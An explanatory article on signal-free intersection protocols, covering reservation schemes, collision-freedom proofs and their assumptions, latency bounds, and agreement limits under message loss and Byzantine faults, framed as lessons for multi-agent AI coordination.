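# How coordination protocols among AI agents fail: evidence from signal-free intersections

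## How vehicles cross an intersection without signals

A signal-free intersection is a road crossing without lights or signs, where vehicles exchange messages to settle the order in which they cross. Engineers began designing such crossings at the end of the 1990s, when cars that could both steer themselves and communicate by radio started to look feasible. The field is best known as autonomous intersection management. *Autonomous Intersection Management* (2023), a review by Abbas-Turki, Mualla and colleagues, describes the area where paths cross as a critical resource that all vehicles share. Nearly everything in the design of these systems follows from the fact that two vehicles on different paths cannot safely use the same part of that area at once.

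At a busy intersection, lights or signs usually determine who goes, but sometimes a police officer provides human arbitration, deciding on the spot which of several agents may proceed. One officer can manage this by directing whole streams of traffic, holding one street while the other moves. A signal-free intersection gives each vehicle its own slot and has little time to do so. Dresner notes in his doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Intersection Management* (2009), that a car travelling at 25 metres per second (about 56 miles per hour) arrives eight seconds after making contact from 200 metres away. Simulated intersections in this literature handle two or more such cars every second.

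The vehicles also do not share a goal. In *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (2008), Dresner and Stone expect each one to act in its own interest and minimise its own travel time, distance and fuel. AI agents working together are in much the same situation, with many programs that have separate aims competing for one resource faster than anyone can supervise. An AI agent here means a language model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and often exchanging messages with other agents. Intersection researchers have had two decades to find out how protocols for this kind of situation fail.

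### The reservation protocol

Dresner and Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, built the design that most later work starts from. It uses two kinds of program: a driver agent, which drives one vehicle and requests reservations for it, and an intersection manager, which is stationed at the crossing and grants or refuses those requests. A reservation permits one vehicle to occupy specified parts of the intersection at specified times. Dresner and Stone compare this to booking a hotel room, where the guest gives an arrival date and a length of stay without needing to know how the hotel allots its rooms.

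The driver agent first sends the manager a Request, whose fifteen fields describe the vehicle (length, width, acceleration and steering limits) and the proposed crossing, including the arrival time, speed, lane and turn. The manager must reply with a Confirm or a Reject. A Confirm gives an arrival time, how early or late the vehicle may be, and a schedule of accelerations to follow inside the intersection. These terms can differ from those in the Request, and the driver agent must cancel if it cannot comply. After a Reject, the driver agent slows the vehicle and sends a new Request.

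A vehicle running early can send a Change-Request for a better slot, and it keeps its old reservation if the manager refuses. A vehicle that cannot arrive on time sends Cancel. After crossing, a vehicle sends Done, and the manager can delete its record.

No vehicle may enter the intersection without a reservation, and a Confirm commits the manager to keeping cross-traffic out of the vehicle's way. Dresner and Stone also chose cautious assumptions about message delivery. A driver agent assumes its Request has not been received until it gets a Confirm, while the manager assumes a Confirm has been received as soon as it sends one. If the Confirm is lost, the reserved slot goes unused and the vehicle loses some time.

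The manager applies a control policy to decide on a Request. The main policy in the 2008 paper, "first come, first served", divides the intersection into an n by n grid of tiles and simulates the vehicle's path to find which tiles it would cover at each time step. If another vehicle has already reserved any of those tiles for the same time, the manager refuses. Otherwise, it reserves them all. The policy first simulates the vehicle accelerating as hard as it can and, if that fails, travelling at constant speed. It doesn't allow the constant-speed option for vehicles that would arrive very slowly, because they would occupy the tiles for too long.

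Real cars are never exactly on time or exactly in lane, so the policy reserves extra space or time around each vehicle as a safety buffer. Dresner and Stone combined a time margin, which covers more road at higher speeds, with a small fixed space margin for sideways error. Tiles at the edge of the intersection get a longer time margin because a fast car leaving the intersection may come up behind one that has just made a slow turn onto the same road.

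Even with buffers, vehicles pass close to one another. Dresner and Stone's workshop paper on mechanical failures, *Mitigating Catastrophic Failure at Intersections of Autonomous Vehicles* (2008), describes "extremely close calls". Their driver agents normally rely on the manager's bookings and ignore other vehicles they sense inside the intersection, because a correctly timed near miss looks like an imminent collision in the sensor data.

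### Two cars on a small grid

Take a crossing ten metres square, cut into four tiles of five metres each, with traffic keeping to the right. Car A is heading north, so it crosses the south-east tile and then the north-east one. Car B is heading east, over the south-west tile and then the south-east. Both are five metres long and both cross at a steady 20 metres per second. The nose of each car therefore reaches a new tile every quarter of a second, and the car covers each tile for half a second. Suppose that the manager keeps at least 0.2 seconds between two users of the same tile. (The numbers are invented for the example.)

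A's Request arrives first, for entry at 8.00 seconds on the common clock. No vehicle has a booking yet, so the manager confirms it. B's Request arrives at 4.00 seconds, for entry at 8.10.

| Request | South-west tile | South-east tile | North-east tile | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, entering at 8.00 | not used | 8.00–8.50 | 8.25–8.75 | Confirm |
| B, entering at 8.10 | 8.10–8.60 | 8.35–8.85 | not used | Reject |
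| B, entering at 8.50 | 8.50–9.00 | 8.75–9.25 | not used | Confirm |

Both cars would be on the south-east tile between 8.35 and 8.50, so the manager rejects B's request. In the 2008 design, B must then wait half a second or half the time left until its arrival, whichever is shorter, before the manager will consider another request. This wait reduces the manager's workload and lets the nearest vehicles ask most often. B can try again at 4.50. It slows down and asks to enter at 8.50, which would put it on the shared tile a quarter of a second after A has left. The manager accepts, so B is delayed by 0.4 seconds but does not have to stop.

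If B's Request had come in first, the manager would have refused A. The shared tile is the first on A's path, so A could not have entered until 9.05, more than a second late, whereas waiting for A would have delayed B by at most 0.35 seconds. "First come, first served" handles requests in the order they arrive, without considering the total delay.

It has the advantage of being quick to compute. If cars cannot overtake within a lane, Abbas-Turki and colleagues give the number of possible orders of passage as

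(n₁ + n₂ + … + n_L)! / (n₁! × n₂! × … × n_L!)

where L is the number of lanes and n₁ to n_L are the numbers of cars waiting in each. Three cars in each of four lanes can go in 369,600 different orders, and every new arrival reopens the question.

### The delay results of 2008

Dresner and Stone measured delay, the extra travel time that the intersection causes, in simulators they wrote. Their early prototype had one lane in each direction, and cars could not turn or accelerate inside the intersection. They compared the reservation system with traffic lights on cycles of 10, 30 and 50 seconds. At the heaviest traffic tested, about one vehicle a second, traffic exceeded the capacity of all the lights, and the queues outgrew the simulated road. The reservation system, with a grid of only two tiles by two, added less than a tenth of a second to the average journey.

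The full simulator had three lanes in each direction, allowed turns, and used a 24-by-24 grid. Under "first come, first served", average delay reached about 0.35 seconds in heavy traffic. In another test, the manager imitated a stop sign by granting reservations only to vehicles that had already stopped. Delay was then about three seconds above the theoretical best in light traffic, and it grew as traffic increased. Overall, the paper claims to reduce delay by two orders of magnitude.

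The hundredfold improvement reported in 2008 drew in other researchers, but it rests on a loose comparison, because the figures for traffic lights came from the prototype and the best reservation figures came from the later simulator. Later tests have also been less favorable. *LIDSA* (Lakas, Ferrag and Debbah, 2026) compared its own method with several others, including a reservation scheme. Both the reservation scheme and the traffic lights received grade F, the lowest on the scale traffic engineers use to rate delay. Researchers testing a new method may not tune the older ones carefully. Still, the size of the gain clearly depends on the load and the simulation setup, so the 2008 figure is best treated as a historical result.

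### Three designs

In the reservation protocol, one central manager decides for all vehicles. In newer versions, its refusals include more information. *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars* (Farina, Todisco and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which one vehicle at a time negotiates with a controller, which answers each proposal with the times when the vehicle may enter and leave each zone. Those times can only be later than the ones proposed, so the negotiation cannot loop. If the negotiation has not finished when the vehicle leaves a marked stretch of the approach, central scheduling stops and all vehicles switch to their fallback (the behaviour an agent adopts when coordination stops working), which is to follow ordinary right-of-way rules.

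A virtual traffic light needs no roadside equipment. The approaching vehicles elect one of themselves to act as the signal. This leader tells the others when to stop and go, and passes the role to another vehicle when it leaves. At any given moment this resembles a central design, except that the manager is one of the vehicles using the intersection and will soon leave.

The virtual traffic light and the scheme in Dresner's thesis are both peer-to-peer, meaning that the vehicles agree among themselves without a manager. Unlike the virtual traffic light, Dresner's scheme also has no leader. Each vehicle broadcasts a Claim giving its lanes and its arrival and departure times, and a Clear if it gives up the attempt. When two Claims conflict, fixed rules rank them. A vehicle already in the intersection has priority over one that is not, and a vehicle stopped at the line has priority over one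 still approaching. Further rules break the remaining ties, with the lowest identification number as the last resort. Every driver agent runs the same calculation on the Claims it has received and enters only if its own Claim is permissible. Dresner meant the scheme for intersections with too little traffic to justify the cost of a manager.

The designs differ in what a car does when it receives no messages. Abbas-Turki and colleagues contrast a vehicle-to-vehicle scheme, in which each car starts with "Go" and changes to "Stop" when it discovers others, with server-based schemes, in which each car starts with "Stop" and has to obtain its "Go". A car with a dead radio would therefore drive on under the vehicle-to-vehicle scheme and wait under the server-based ones.

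A central design still has an arbiter, even without an officer or lights. The manager, which Dresner and Stone call an "arbiter agent", is a machine that decides case by case under a rule that people chose beforehand. They objected to running all traffic from one computer, partly because it would be a single point of failure, but their design still puts a single computer in charge of each crossing.

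Lakas and colleagues recently used a language model to assign the right of way. The model receives the intended movement and priority of the leading vehicle on each approach, along with the queue behind it, and decides who goes first. A conventional program then converts the decision into speeds. Because the model is slow, the system queries it when a vehicle comes within 400 metres and enforces the answer only from 200 metres, which leaves about 14 seconds for a response at city speed. The system also stores past answers for reuse, and in medium traffic up to 98.8 per cent of decisions came from that store.

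### Safety, liveness and kinds of fault

Computer scientists distinguish two kinds of properties that a protocol can guarantee. A safety property means that something bad never happens, such as two vehicles occupying the same tile at the same time. A liveness property means that something good eventually happens, such as every waiting vehicle getting across. Dresner and Stone require both, under the headings of safety and of avoiding deadlock and starvation. Either is easy to achieve alone. A manager that refuses every Request prevents collisions but lets no vehicle cross, while one that confirms every Request keeps traffic moving only until vehicles collide.

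Early versions of the system lost liveness without any fault. In a prototype that treated the whole intersection as a single tile, delay rose gradually with traffic and then sharply. Cars could not accelerate while crossing, so a car that had slowed down to wait for a slot crossed slowly and held the tile for longer. The next car had to slow down more, and so on until nothing moved. Some driver agents ended up with reservations so long that they exhausted the computer's memory. Letting cars accelerate inside the intersection fixed the problem.

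Starvation at the head of a lane needed a different remedy. A car at the front that had failed to get a slot could find that cars behind it, expecting to speed up soon, had booked the very tiles it needed. They could not use them, being stuck behind it, and had to cancel, but the same thing could happen again many times over. The manager does not know where the cars are, so Dresner and Stone had it estimate each one's distance from the Request:

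d = v × (tₐ − t)

Here v is the proposed speed on arrival, tₐ the proposed arrival time and t the present time. After refusing a car at distance d, the manager also refuses any car that appears to be farther back in the same lane, until a request from that lane succeeds. A car stopped at the line has a distance of zero, so no car behind it can enter first. The accuracy of the distance estimate depends on the times and speeds in the Requests. Dresner and Stone argue that vehicles have no incentive to misstate these, which may well be right for a car whose only goal is to get across.

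One kind of fault is an omission fault, in which a message is lost or a participant stops sending messages. If a car's transmitter fails after the manager has confirmed its slot, the car cannot send Cancel, and the tiles stay booked but empty. Omission faults are more dangerous without a manager. A driver agent that has missed another's Claim may calculate that its own Claim is permissible and enter the intersection, and Dresner acknowledges that this can cause a collision.

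A Byzantine fault is worse because the participant behaves arbitrarily and may tell different things to different peers. A car might tell vehicles on one side of the intersection that it will turn right and those on the other that it will go straight, so that each group works out a different order of passage. Under a manager, the simplest lie would be to pose as an ambulance. Dresner and Stone's emergency policy grants reservations only in lanes where an emergency vehicle is approaching, so one false claim would shut every other lane. They recognized the danger and left the remedy to cryptography, but a digital signature shows who sent a message, not whether the message is true. Their safety goal covers vehicles only "as long as they follow the protocol", so it does not cover a Byzantine car.

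### Where such protocols run today

As of late 2026, no public road appears to rely on one of these protocols for everyday traffic. Farina and colleagues report that most studies are still simulations or mathematical models, and that field trials typically involve two or three vehicles at a single, tightly controlled crossing. The standard European messages for coordinating manoeuvres were still in draft when they wrote, so their demonstration with four model cars had to use a general-purpose messaging protocol.

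The closest thing to real use is in Germany. In *Real-World Evaluation of two Cooperative Intersection Management Approaches* (2024), a nearby server directed three connected automated cars as they approached a junction at a pilot site in Ulm-Lehr. Researchers at Ulm University also report test drives among human drivers in public traffic in *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic* (2025). These were experiments, and the junctions went back to normal afterwards. In the United States, the demonstrations described in the Department of Transportation's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* use radio messages to assist traffic lights, for instance by clearing the way for an ambulance or warning of a car about to run a red light.

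There is no accident record to study, but the intersection is an unusually clean case for anyone thinking about AI agents. Each participant's goal is to get across soon, and the shared resource is defined down to the tile and the fraction of a second. The harm is a collision, and nobody disputes whether one has occurred. Vague instructions can therefore mostly be ruled out as an explanation for a failure. Agents that edit the same software or trade in the same market seldom have their goals, resources and harms defined so exactly, and when they fail together it can be hard to tell whether the protocol was at fault or the instructions were vague.

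*Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (2025) points out that the way one intersection schedules vehicles can change the routes drivers choose, and so cause congestion elsewhere in the network. An intersection manager could keep all its commitments at its own crossing and still cause this congestion, without having any record of it.

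## Proofs that vehicles will not collide, and what they assume

In the reservation protocol, the manager keeps a table showing which vehicle, if any, holds each tile at each moment, and it never assigns a tile to more than one vehicle at a time. No vehicle may enter without a reservation, and a vehicle that has one stays on the tiles it holds. Two vehicles can therefore never be on the same tile at the same time.

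In symbols, let H(s, t) be the vehicle that holds tile s at time t. The proof needs one condition, for every vehicle i:

if i is on tile s at time t, then H(s, t) = i

If vehicles i and j were both on tile s at time t, H(s, t) would equal both i and j, so they would be the same vehicle. This proof holds however the manager chooses between requests, so Dresner and Stone can let the manager switch policies while traffic is flowing.

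The condition is hard to meet on a road. A car must follow its reserved path on schedule, so its brakes, steering and position sensors must work, and its clock must agree with the manager's. In the two-car example, car A leaves the shared tile at 8.50 seconds and car B reaches it at 8.75. If B's clock is 0.3 seconds fast, B arrives at 8.45 and hits A. Even simulators have errors of this kind. Dresner and Stone's simulator advanced in steps of 0.02 seconds, during which a car at 25 metres per second moves half a metre, and they found that dividing time this way was enough to weaken the guarantee that only one car occupies a tile at a time. Safety buffers absorb small errors like these, but Dresner and Stone concede that no reasonable buffer can cover a blowout or failed brakes.

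### When a message goes missing

Dresner and Stone say that a lost message can cause delay but never a collision. This is true as long as, for each car, the manager still holds every slot the car is prepared to use. The manager may also hold slots that no car will use, which wastes space but causes no collisions.

If a Request never arrives, the manager books nothing and sends no reply, so the car has no reservation, slows down and tries again. A missing Reject has the same effect, because the manager has again booked nothing. The published rules tell a car to wait for an answer before sending anything else, so the driver agent needs a timeout before it can retry.

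A lost Confirm message only wastes the reserved slot. The reservation cannot block the car's next Request, because the manager checks only for tiles held by other vehicles.

A lost Cancel also leaves tiles booked and empty. The manager answers a Cancel with an Acknowledge. If that reply is lost, the manager may already have given the tiles to another car, so the car must give up its slot as soon as it sends the Cancel, as the protocol requires. If a Done is lost, the manager is left only with a record of tiles whose reserved time has passed.

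The published rules for changing a reservation can allow a collision if a message is lost. When the manager confirms a Change-Request, it releases the old slot immediately, but the car must follow the last Confirm it has received. Suppose car A has cancelled, and car B, which is booked to enter at 8.50, asks to enter at 8.00 instead. The manager agrees and releases B's old tiles, but its Confirm is lost. A northbound car C then books the shared tile from 8.95 to 9.45. B keeps to its old reservation and is on that tile from 8.75 to 9.25, so B and C collide even though the manager and both cars have followed the rules. The manager could prevent this by holding both slots until B acknowledges the new one, but this would leave some space unused.

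### Corridors from temporal logic

The exclusive-tile argument takes for granted that a car is able to follow its reservation. Munhoz Arfvidsson, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Intersection Management*, compute whether it can. They begin with a specification in temporal logic, a formal language that includes the operators ◇ ("at some time") and □ ("at all times"). For vehicle j, the specification is

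φⱼ = ◇gⱼ ∧ □cⱼ ∧ □¬(dⱼ,₁ ∨ … ∨ dⱼ,ⱼ₋₁)

Vehicle j must eventually reach its exit (g), must always respect the road layout and the traffic rules (c), and must never enter a region reserved for a vehicle with a lower number (d). The numbers give the order of priority, which can be the order of arrival. Each vehicle is responsible only for avoiding those with lower numbers. This covers every possible collision, since one vehicle in any pair has a lower number than the other.

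Reachability analysis turns the specification into a calculation. A program works backwards from the exit to find every combination of position, heading, speed and time from which some sequence of steering and acceleration would satisfy φⱼ. A vehicle can cross safely if its state z at time t lies in this set:

(z, t) ∈ R(G; C ∩ Dᶜ)

R(G; …) is the set of states from which the vehicle can reach its exit G without leaving the region given after the semicolon. That region is everything the rules permit (C) except what is reserved for earlier vehicles (D).

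*Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, introduced this calculation. Reserving the whole set for each car would waste much of the intersection, since the set includes trajectories on which the car crawls across and blocks those behind. The later method narrows the set to a corridor by fixing the car's entry time and giving it a window in which to leave. A long window takes space from other cars, while a very short one may leave no possible trajectory.

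Once the car is inside, a service sends it the range of accelerations that will keep it in the corridor. This is the safety filter. The car's own software can choose any acceleration within that range. In one simulated case, a car moving at moderate speed could use its full range of acceleration, but a stationary car was not allowed to brake, presumably because braking would have made it miss its exit window.

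A car that starts in its corridor and respects the limits is guaranteed to leave the intersection without a collision. This guarantee depends on accurate measurements of the car's state and on a mathematical model of the car that does not include skidding. It also requires a shared clock, because the corridor is defined in time as well as space.

Munhoz Arfvidsson and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. Computing the driving limits took less than two milliseconds, but computing a corridor took 1.2 to 2.6 seconds, averaging 1.9. Each corridor depends on the earlier ones, so their desktop machine could admit about one car every two seconds. That is no more than about a quarter of what the simulated intersections of 2008 handled. Faster hardware would narrow the gap, but for now the stronger guarantee comes with a much lower capacity.

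### Delay, buffers and capacity

By the time a position report reaches the manager, the car has moved on. At 20 metres per second, a delay of 0.15 seconds (an illustrative figure) means that it has travelled

20 × 0.15 = 3 metres

A manager that knows only the reported position has to keep those three metres clear as well.

Liu, Nicolai-Scanio and colleagues (2020), in *Latency-Robust Control of High-Speed Signal-Free Intersections*, reduce the cost by predicting the car's movement. In their model, a roadside unit sends each car a target speed once every time step of length δ, and the car's actual speed stays within ε of the target. If messages take time θ to arrive, the unit can predict where the car will be at the next step to within a stretch of road of length

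2ε(θ + δ)

They derive a lower bound on the intersection's capacity F, in vehicles per second. It assumes the worst case, in which cars from the two crossing roads take turns:

F ≥ v / (2ε(θ + δ) + hv)

where v is the top speed and h is the minimum time gap between cars on different roads. The table below uses invented but plausible values: v = 20 metres per second, ε = 1 metre per second, δ = 1 second and h = 0.5 seconds.

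| Case | Uncertainty in position | Guaranteed capacity |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 2.0 m | 6,000 vehicles an hour |
| Delay of 0.15 s, with prediction | 2.3 m | 5,854 vehicles an hour |
| Delay of 0.15 s, without prediction | 5.0 m | 4,800 vehicles an hour |

The last row adds the full three metres to the uncertainty in the first row. The delay reduces capacity by 20 per cent without prediction and by about 2.4 per cent with it. Prediction works because a car cannot change its speed much in 0.15 seconds. Even if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it is only nine centimetres behind its predicted position. But the error grows with the square of the delay, so after one second without messages it would be four metres.

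For safety, Liu and colleagues compare the farthest forward that the following car i could be with the farthest back that its leader, car i − 1, could be. Their first theorem says that a safe speed command exists exactly when the follower, braking as hard as its limits allow, would satisfy

max xᵢ ≤ min xᵢ₋₁ − h uᵢ

where x is position and u is the commanded speed.

The paper's abstract promises safety from then on, provided that the cars start safely. The theorem for later time steps is weaker, because it also requires the commanded speeds to satisfy a further inequality at every step. For two cars that each hold a steady speed, this inequality reduces to

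uᵢ ≤ uᵢ₋₁ − (aδ + ε)/2

where a is the maximum acceleration. The follower has to be slower than the leader, so two cars travelling at the same steady speed do not qualify. They may still be perfectly safe, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the theorem does not prove it.

The result also assumes that the delay is known and much shorter than one time step, that messages are late but never lost, and that cars obey their commands to within ε, which a car cannot do if its brakes fail.

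### Cars that plan their own crossing

In *Decentralized Optimal Control of Connected Automated Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections*, Zhang and Cassandras (2019) leave the driving decisions to each car. A coordinator numbers the cars as they arrive and passes information between them. Each car then computes the acceleration that best balances its travel time and energy use.

Their main safety theorem gives the earliest time at which car i may enter the central square. This is the latest of several times, and the one that prevents side-on collisions is

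tᵢ(enter) ≥ tₗ(leave)

where l is the last car before i in the queue whose path crosses i's. The others deal with cars in the same lane, cars leaving by the same road, the order of the queue, and how soon car i can physically get there. Car i needs information about at most four earlier cars. It can ignore the rest because those four have already satisfied the same conditions with respect to the cars before them.

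This design treats the whole central square as a single tile whenever two paths cross. That simplifies the proof but wastes space that a finer grid would let cars share.

Zhang and Cassandras assume that cars keep to the coordinator's order, never overtake or change lanes, and decide where to turn before they begin the approach. In their equations, each car accelerates exactly as commanded, with no allowance for worn brakes or sensor error. The cars also need a common clock for their entry and exit times to be meaningful. Each car must begin its approach at a safe distance from the one in front. If it doesn't, the planning problem has no solution, and the car can only try to restore the gap as quickly as possible. Zhang and Cassandras suggest adding a stretch of road before the approach where cars can adjust their speeds and spacing.

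Each car plans for itself, but one coordinator sets the crossing order. Getting cars to agree on an order without a coordinator, over unreliable radio, is a separate problem with its own limits.

### Why liveness is harder to prove

For vehicles whose transmitters may fail, *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols* (2024) adds a third property, validity, to safety and liveness. Validity means that a vehicle crosses only from the front of its lane. A protocol under which no vehicle ever moves is both valid and safe. A designer can therefore fix a doubtful case in a safety proof by making the vehicle wait, but every such fix makes liveness harder to prove.

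Waiting is safe only outside the intersection. Dresner and Stone warn against ordering every car to stop after a crash, because cars that would otherwise have cleared the intersection become obstacles.

An apparent mistake in their 2008 pseudocode breaks one of the two properties but not the other. The manager is supposed to ignore a rejected car until its waiting period is over. As printed, the test is reversed, so the manager rejects the car once the period is over. A car that waited as instructed would never get a reservation, but it would not hit anything.

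A common way to lose liveness is deadlock, in which each member of a group is waiting for another to move. For example, four cars might each occupy one tile of a two-by-two grid. The northbound car is on the south-east tile and needs the north-east tile, which a westbound car occupies. The westbound car needs the north-west tile, which a southbound car occupies. The southbound car needs the south-west tile, where an eastbound car is waiting for the south-east tile. No tile has two cars on it, but none of the cars can ever move.

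The reservation protocol avoids this kind of deadlock by granting a car's whole path or none of it. An earlier scheme by Rasche and Naumann used a separate token for each point where paths cross, and a car had to collect every token it needed before crossing. According to Dresner and Stone, the scheme used priorities to prevent deadlock, but Rasche and Naumann did not show that it would work with unreliable communication. In *A-DRIVE* (2022), connected vehicles instead detect a deadlock after it forms and then recover from it.

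A system without deadlock can still leave one car waiting indefinitely while others keep moving. Dresner and Stone's remedy estimates each car's distance from the intersection, but it works only within a single lane, and they claim only that it makes the right order more likely. Cars in other lanes could still keep booking the tiles that a waiting car needs.

Kowshik, Caveney and Kumar set out in 2011 to prove safety and liveness together. *Safe and Efficient Intersection Control of Connected and Autonomous Intersection Traffic* (Lu, 2018) describes their scheme, which assigns time slots for crossing and keeps an up-to-date failsafe manoeuvre for every car. This manoeuvre is a plan that the car can carry out safely if it receives nothing further. At each step, the car either gets a new safe plan or continues with the old one, so a car that is safe at one step remains safe at the next. The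 time slots help with liveness by giving each car a definite turn. Kim and Kumar later showed both properties for a method in which cars repeatedly recompute collision-free motions.

Lu proves that his algorithm is free of deadlock and starvation. Only the car at the head of each lane negotiates, so cars farther back cannot book the tiles it needs. If its proposed path conflicts with another, the intersection modifies the path instead of refusing it. But each car decides for itself whether it is at the head of its lane, so the guarantee relies on cars judging and reporting this correctly.

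The simplest liveness argument uses a queue. If k cars are ahead and each clears the intersection within T seconds of its turn, the wait is at most kT seconds. If the front car stalls before the line, T becomes infinite, and the cars behind it may never cross, even though the stall puts nobody's safety at risk.

*Distributed Platoon Control for Safe and Smooth Crossing at an Unsignalized Intersection* (Hu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof for cars that have no coordinator. It covers an odd number of cars, 2N + 1, on a closed road that crosses itself once, like a figure of eight. Each car adjusts its speed to keep an even distance from the next. If the two cars closest to the crossing are about to arrive together, one speeds up and the other slows down. The proof shows that the cars never meet at the crossing and settle into even spacing at a constant speed, so every car keeps getting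 across.

The odd number matters. The crossing divides the loop in half, so two cars can meet there only if they are exactly half a loop apart. With even spacing, this would require a whole number m such that

m / (2N + 1) = 1/2

and no such number exists. If one more car joined, the total would be even, every car would have another exactly opposite it, and even spacing would bring each pair to the crossing together. Hu and colleagues also require the cars to start close to the desired spacing, and they treat each car as a point with no length. They have removed the need for a coordinator, but at the price of conditions that an ordinary road would rarely meet.

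### What breaks the assumptions

All of these proofs assume that vehicles obey the protocol, which is hard to guarantee on public roads. In *Smart transportation systems need to reckon with rogues* (ASU News, 2020), Aviral Shrivastava, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, expects autonomous and human-driven cars to share the roads for an extended period. The table lists the main assumptions, including obedience, alongside ordinary events that would break them.

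| Assumption | Proofs that rely on it | Event that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Every vehicle obeys | All | A human driver enters without permission |
| The car can follow its planned path | All | A tyre bursts, the brakes fail or the road is icy |
| Errors in measured position and speed stay within the margin | All | A sensor fails, or an attacker feeds it false data |
| Clocks agree | Dresner and Stone; Munhoz Arfvidsson and colleagues; Zhang and Cassandras | A car's clock drifts by a few tenths of a second |
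| The manager still holds the slot that the car intends to use | Dresner and Stone | The reply to a Change-Request is lost |
| Delay is much shorter than one time step | Liu and colleagues | The radio channel becomes congested |
| Cars start at a safe distance | Liu and colleagues; Zhang and Cassandras; Hu and colleagues | A car pulls out of a driveway near the intersection |
| Cars stay in lane and keep to their chosen turn | Zhang and Cassandras | A parked van blocks the lane |
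| The car at the front eventually crosses | Lu; the queue argument | The car at the front breaks down |
| The number of cars is odd | Hu and colleagues | One car joins or leaves the loop |

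## Central managers and peer-to-peer agreement when messages are lost

Cars that cross without a central manager must agree by radio on who goes first, and any message can be lost. Under these conditions, no protocol can guarantee that they will all reach the same decision. The proof dates from the 1970s and is usually presented as the Two Generals' Problem.

### The two-generals problem

Two generals camp on opposite sides of an enemy. If both attack, they win, but a general who attacks alone loses his army. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture any messenger they send. The first general proposes an attack at dawn, but he will not attack until he knows that his message arrived. The second general sends an acknowledgment, but he will not attack until he knows that the acknowledgment arrived. In *Randomization Can Be a Healer*, Moniz, Neves and colleagues trace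 the problem to Gray's "generals paradox" of 1978 and to a 1975 paper in which Akkoyunlu and colleagues pointed out that such an exchange never ends.

The same problem arises for two cars, A and B. Each starts out either ready or not ready to follow a shared crossing plan, and each must eventually choose "cooperate" or "stop". A satisfactory protocol would meet three conditions:

- Both cars make the same choice.
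- If neither car is ready, both stop.
- If both cars are ready and every message arrives, both cooperate.

Suppose some protocol meets all three. In one run, both cars are ready, every message arrives, and both choose to cooperate by the end of round r. If the last message from A to B is lost, A has received exactly what it received before, so it still cooperates, and B must therefore cooperate too. If the last message from B to A is also lost, B cannot detect the difference and still cooperates, so A must as well. Repeating this step removes every message, and both cars still cooperate without having received anything.

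Now suppose that B was not ready. A has received nothing from B either way, so it still cooperates, and B must cooperate too. Then suppose that A was not ready either. B still cooperates, so A must too. Both cars then cooperate although neither is ready. This violates the second condition, so no such protocol can exist, however many acknowledgments it uses.

This argument covers protocols in which a car's choice depends only on its starting state and the messages it has received. A protocol that also uses random numbers can do better, but only up to a point. Let ε be its chance of disagreement under the worst possible pattern of losses. Any protocol that finishes in r rounds has

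ε ≥ 1 / (r + 1)

The proof assigns each car a level based on what it knows about the other. A car starts at level 0, reaches level 1 when it receives a message from the other car, reaches level 2 when it learns that the other car has reached level 1, and so on. A car at level 0 cannot rule out that the other car is unready and has received nothing. In that case the other car would have to stop, because it could not rule out that neither car is ready. The car at level 0 can therefore cooperate with probability at most ε, or the two would disagree too often. Each further level raises this limit by at most ε. After r rounds with no losses, both cars are at level r and must cooperate with certainty, so (r + 1)ε must be at least 1.

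With nine rounds, the worst-case chance of disagreement is at least 10 per cent. A protocol by Varghese and Lynch comes close to this limit. One car picks a random whole number from 1 to r, the number of rounds, and attaches it to its messages. A car cooperates only if both cars are ready and its own level has reached that number. The two cars' levels never differ by more than one, so only one value of the number can make them disagree. The chance of picking that value is at most 1/r, or about 11 per cent for nine rounds.

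Lowering the bound to 1 per cent would take 99 rounds, or about ten seconds at ten broadcasts a second. But the fast car in Dresner's example arrives eight seconds after making contact.

The bound applies to any number of vehicles within range of one another, even if all are honest and work in synchronised rounds. It assumes the worst pattern of message loss for the protocol, although that pattern cannot depend on the random number. It does not mean that one attempt in ten will fail on an ordinary road.

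### How few losses are enough

The two-generals argument allows every message to be lost, but far fewer losses are enough to make agreement impossible to guarantee. Santoro and Widmayer showed in 1989 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement among n participants if n − 1 or more messages can be lost in each round. This holds even if only a strong majority has to make the same choice.

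When four cars each send a message to the other three, they exchange twelve messages a round, and losing three of them can prevent agreement. The losses do the most harm when all three messages come from the same car. Each car reaches the others with a single radio broadcast, so a truck that blocks one broadcast can cause all three losses.

Agreement is difficult because a different car may fall silent in each round. If only one car could ever fail, and it stayed silent from then on, the others could agree after two rounds of repeating everything they had received.

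Moniz and colleagues use randomness to get around this limit. In their protocol, no two participants ever decide differently, whatever the losses. At least k of the n participants will eventually decide, provided that from some point on the number of losses per round is no more than

⌈n/2⌉ (n − k) + k − 2

where ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up. With ten participants and k = 6, this allows 24 losses a round, compared with eight under the Santoro and Widmayer limit. The protocol sets no deadline, however. It reaches a decision with probability 1, but a car has to know whether to brake before it reaches the line, so it would still need a default for the case in which no decision has arrived.

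### Participants that lie

All these results assume honest participants. If f of them may have Byzantine faults, such as lying to the others, and messages are unsigned, guaranteed agreement requires at least 3f + 1 participants in total. That means at least four participants to tolerate one faulty one, and seven to tolerate two.

With only three cars, an honest car cannot always tell which of the other two is lying. Suppose C tells A that the northbound road goes first and tells B that the eastbound road does. When A and B compare what they heard, B reports that C said "east." A would hear the same report if C had said "north" to both and B were lying. With a fourth car, D, the honest cars can compare three versions of what C said and take the majority, which gives each of them the same answer.

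Signatures relax the requirement, because if C signed two contradictory messages, A and B could compare them and see that C had lied. But the 3f + 1 rule also assumes that every message arrives. *Distributed Consensus Network* (2025) points out that a Byzantine participant in a wireless network can jam the others' messages as well as lie.

### Electing a virtual traffic light

In a virtual traffic light, the approaching cars need to agree only on which one leads. The 2018 survey *Unconventional Arterial Intersection Designs under Connected and Automated Vehicle Environment* described guaranteeing exactly one leader as still "a major barrier" to using virtual traffic lights.

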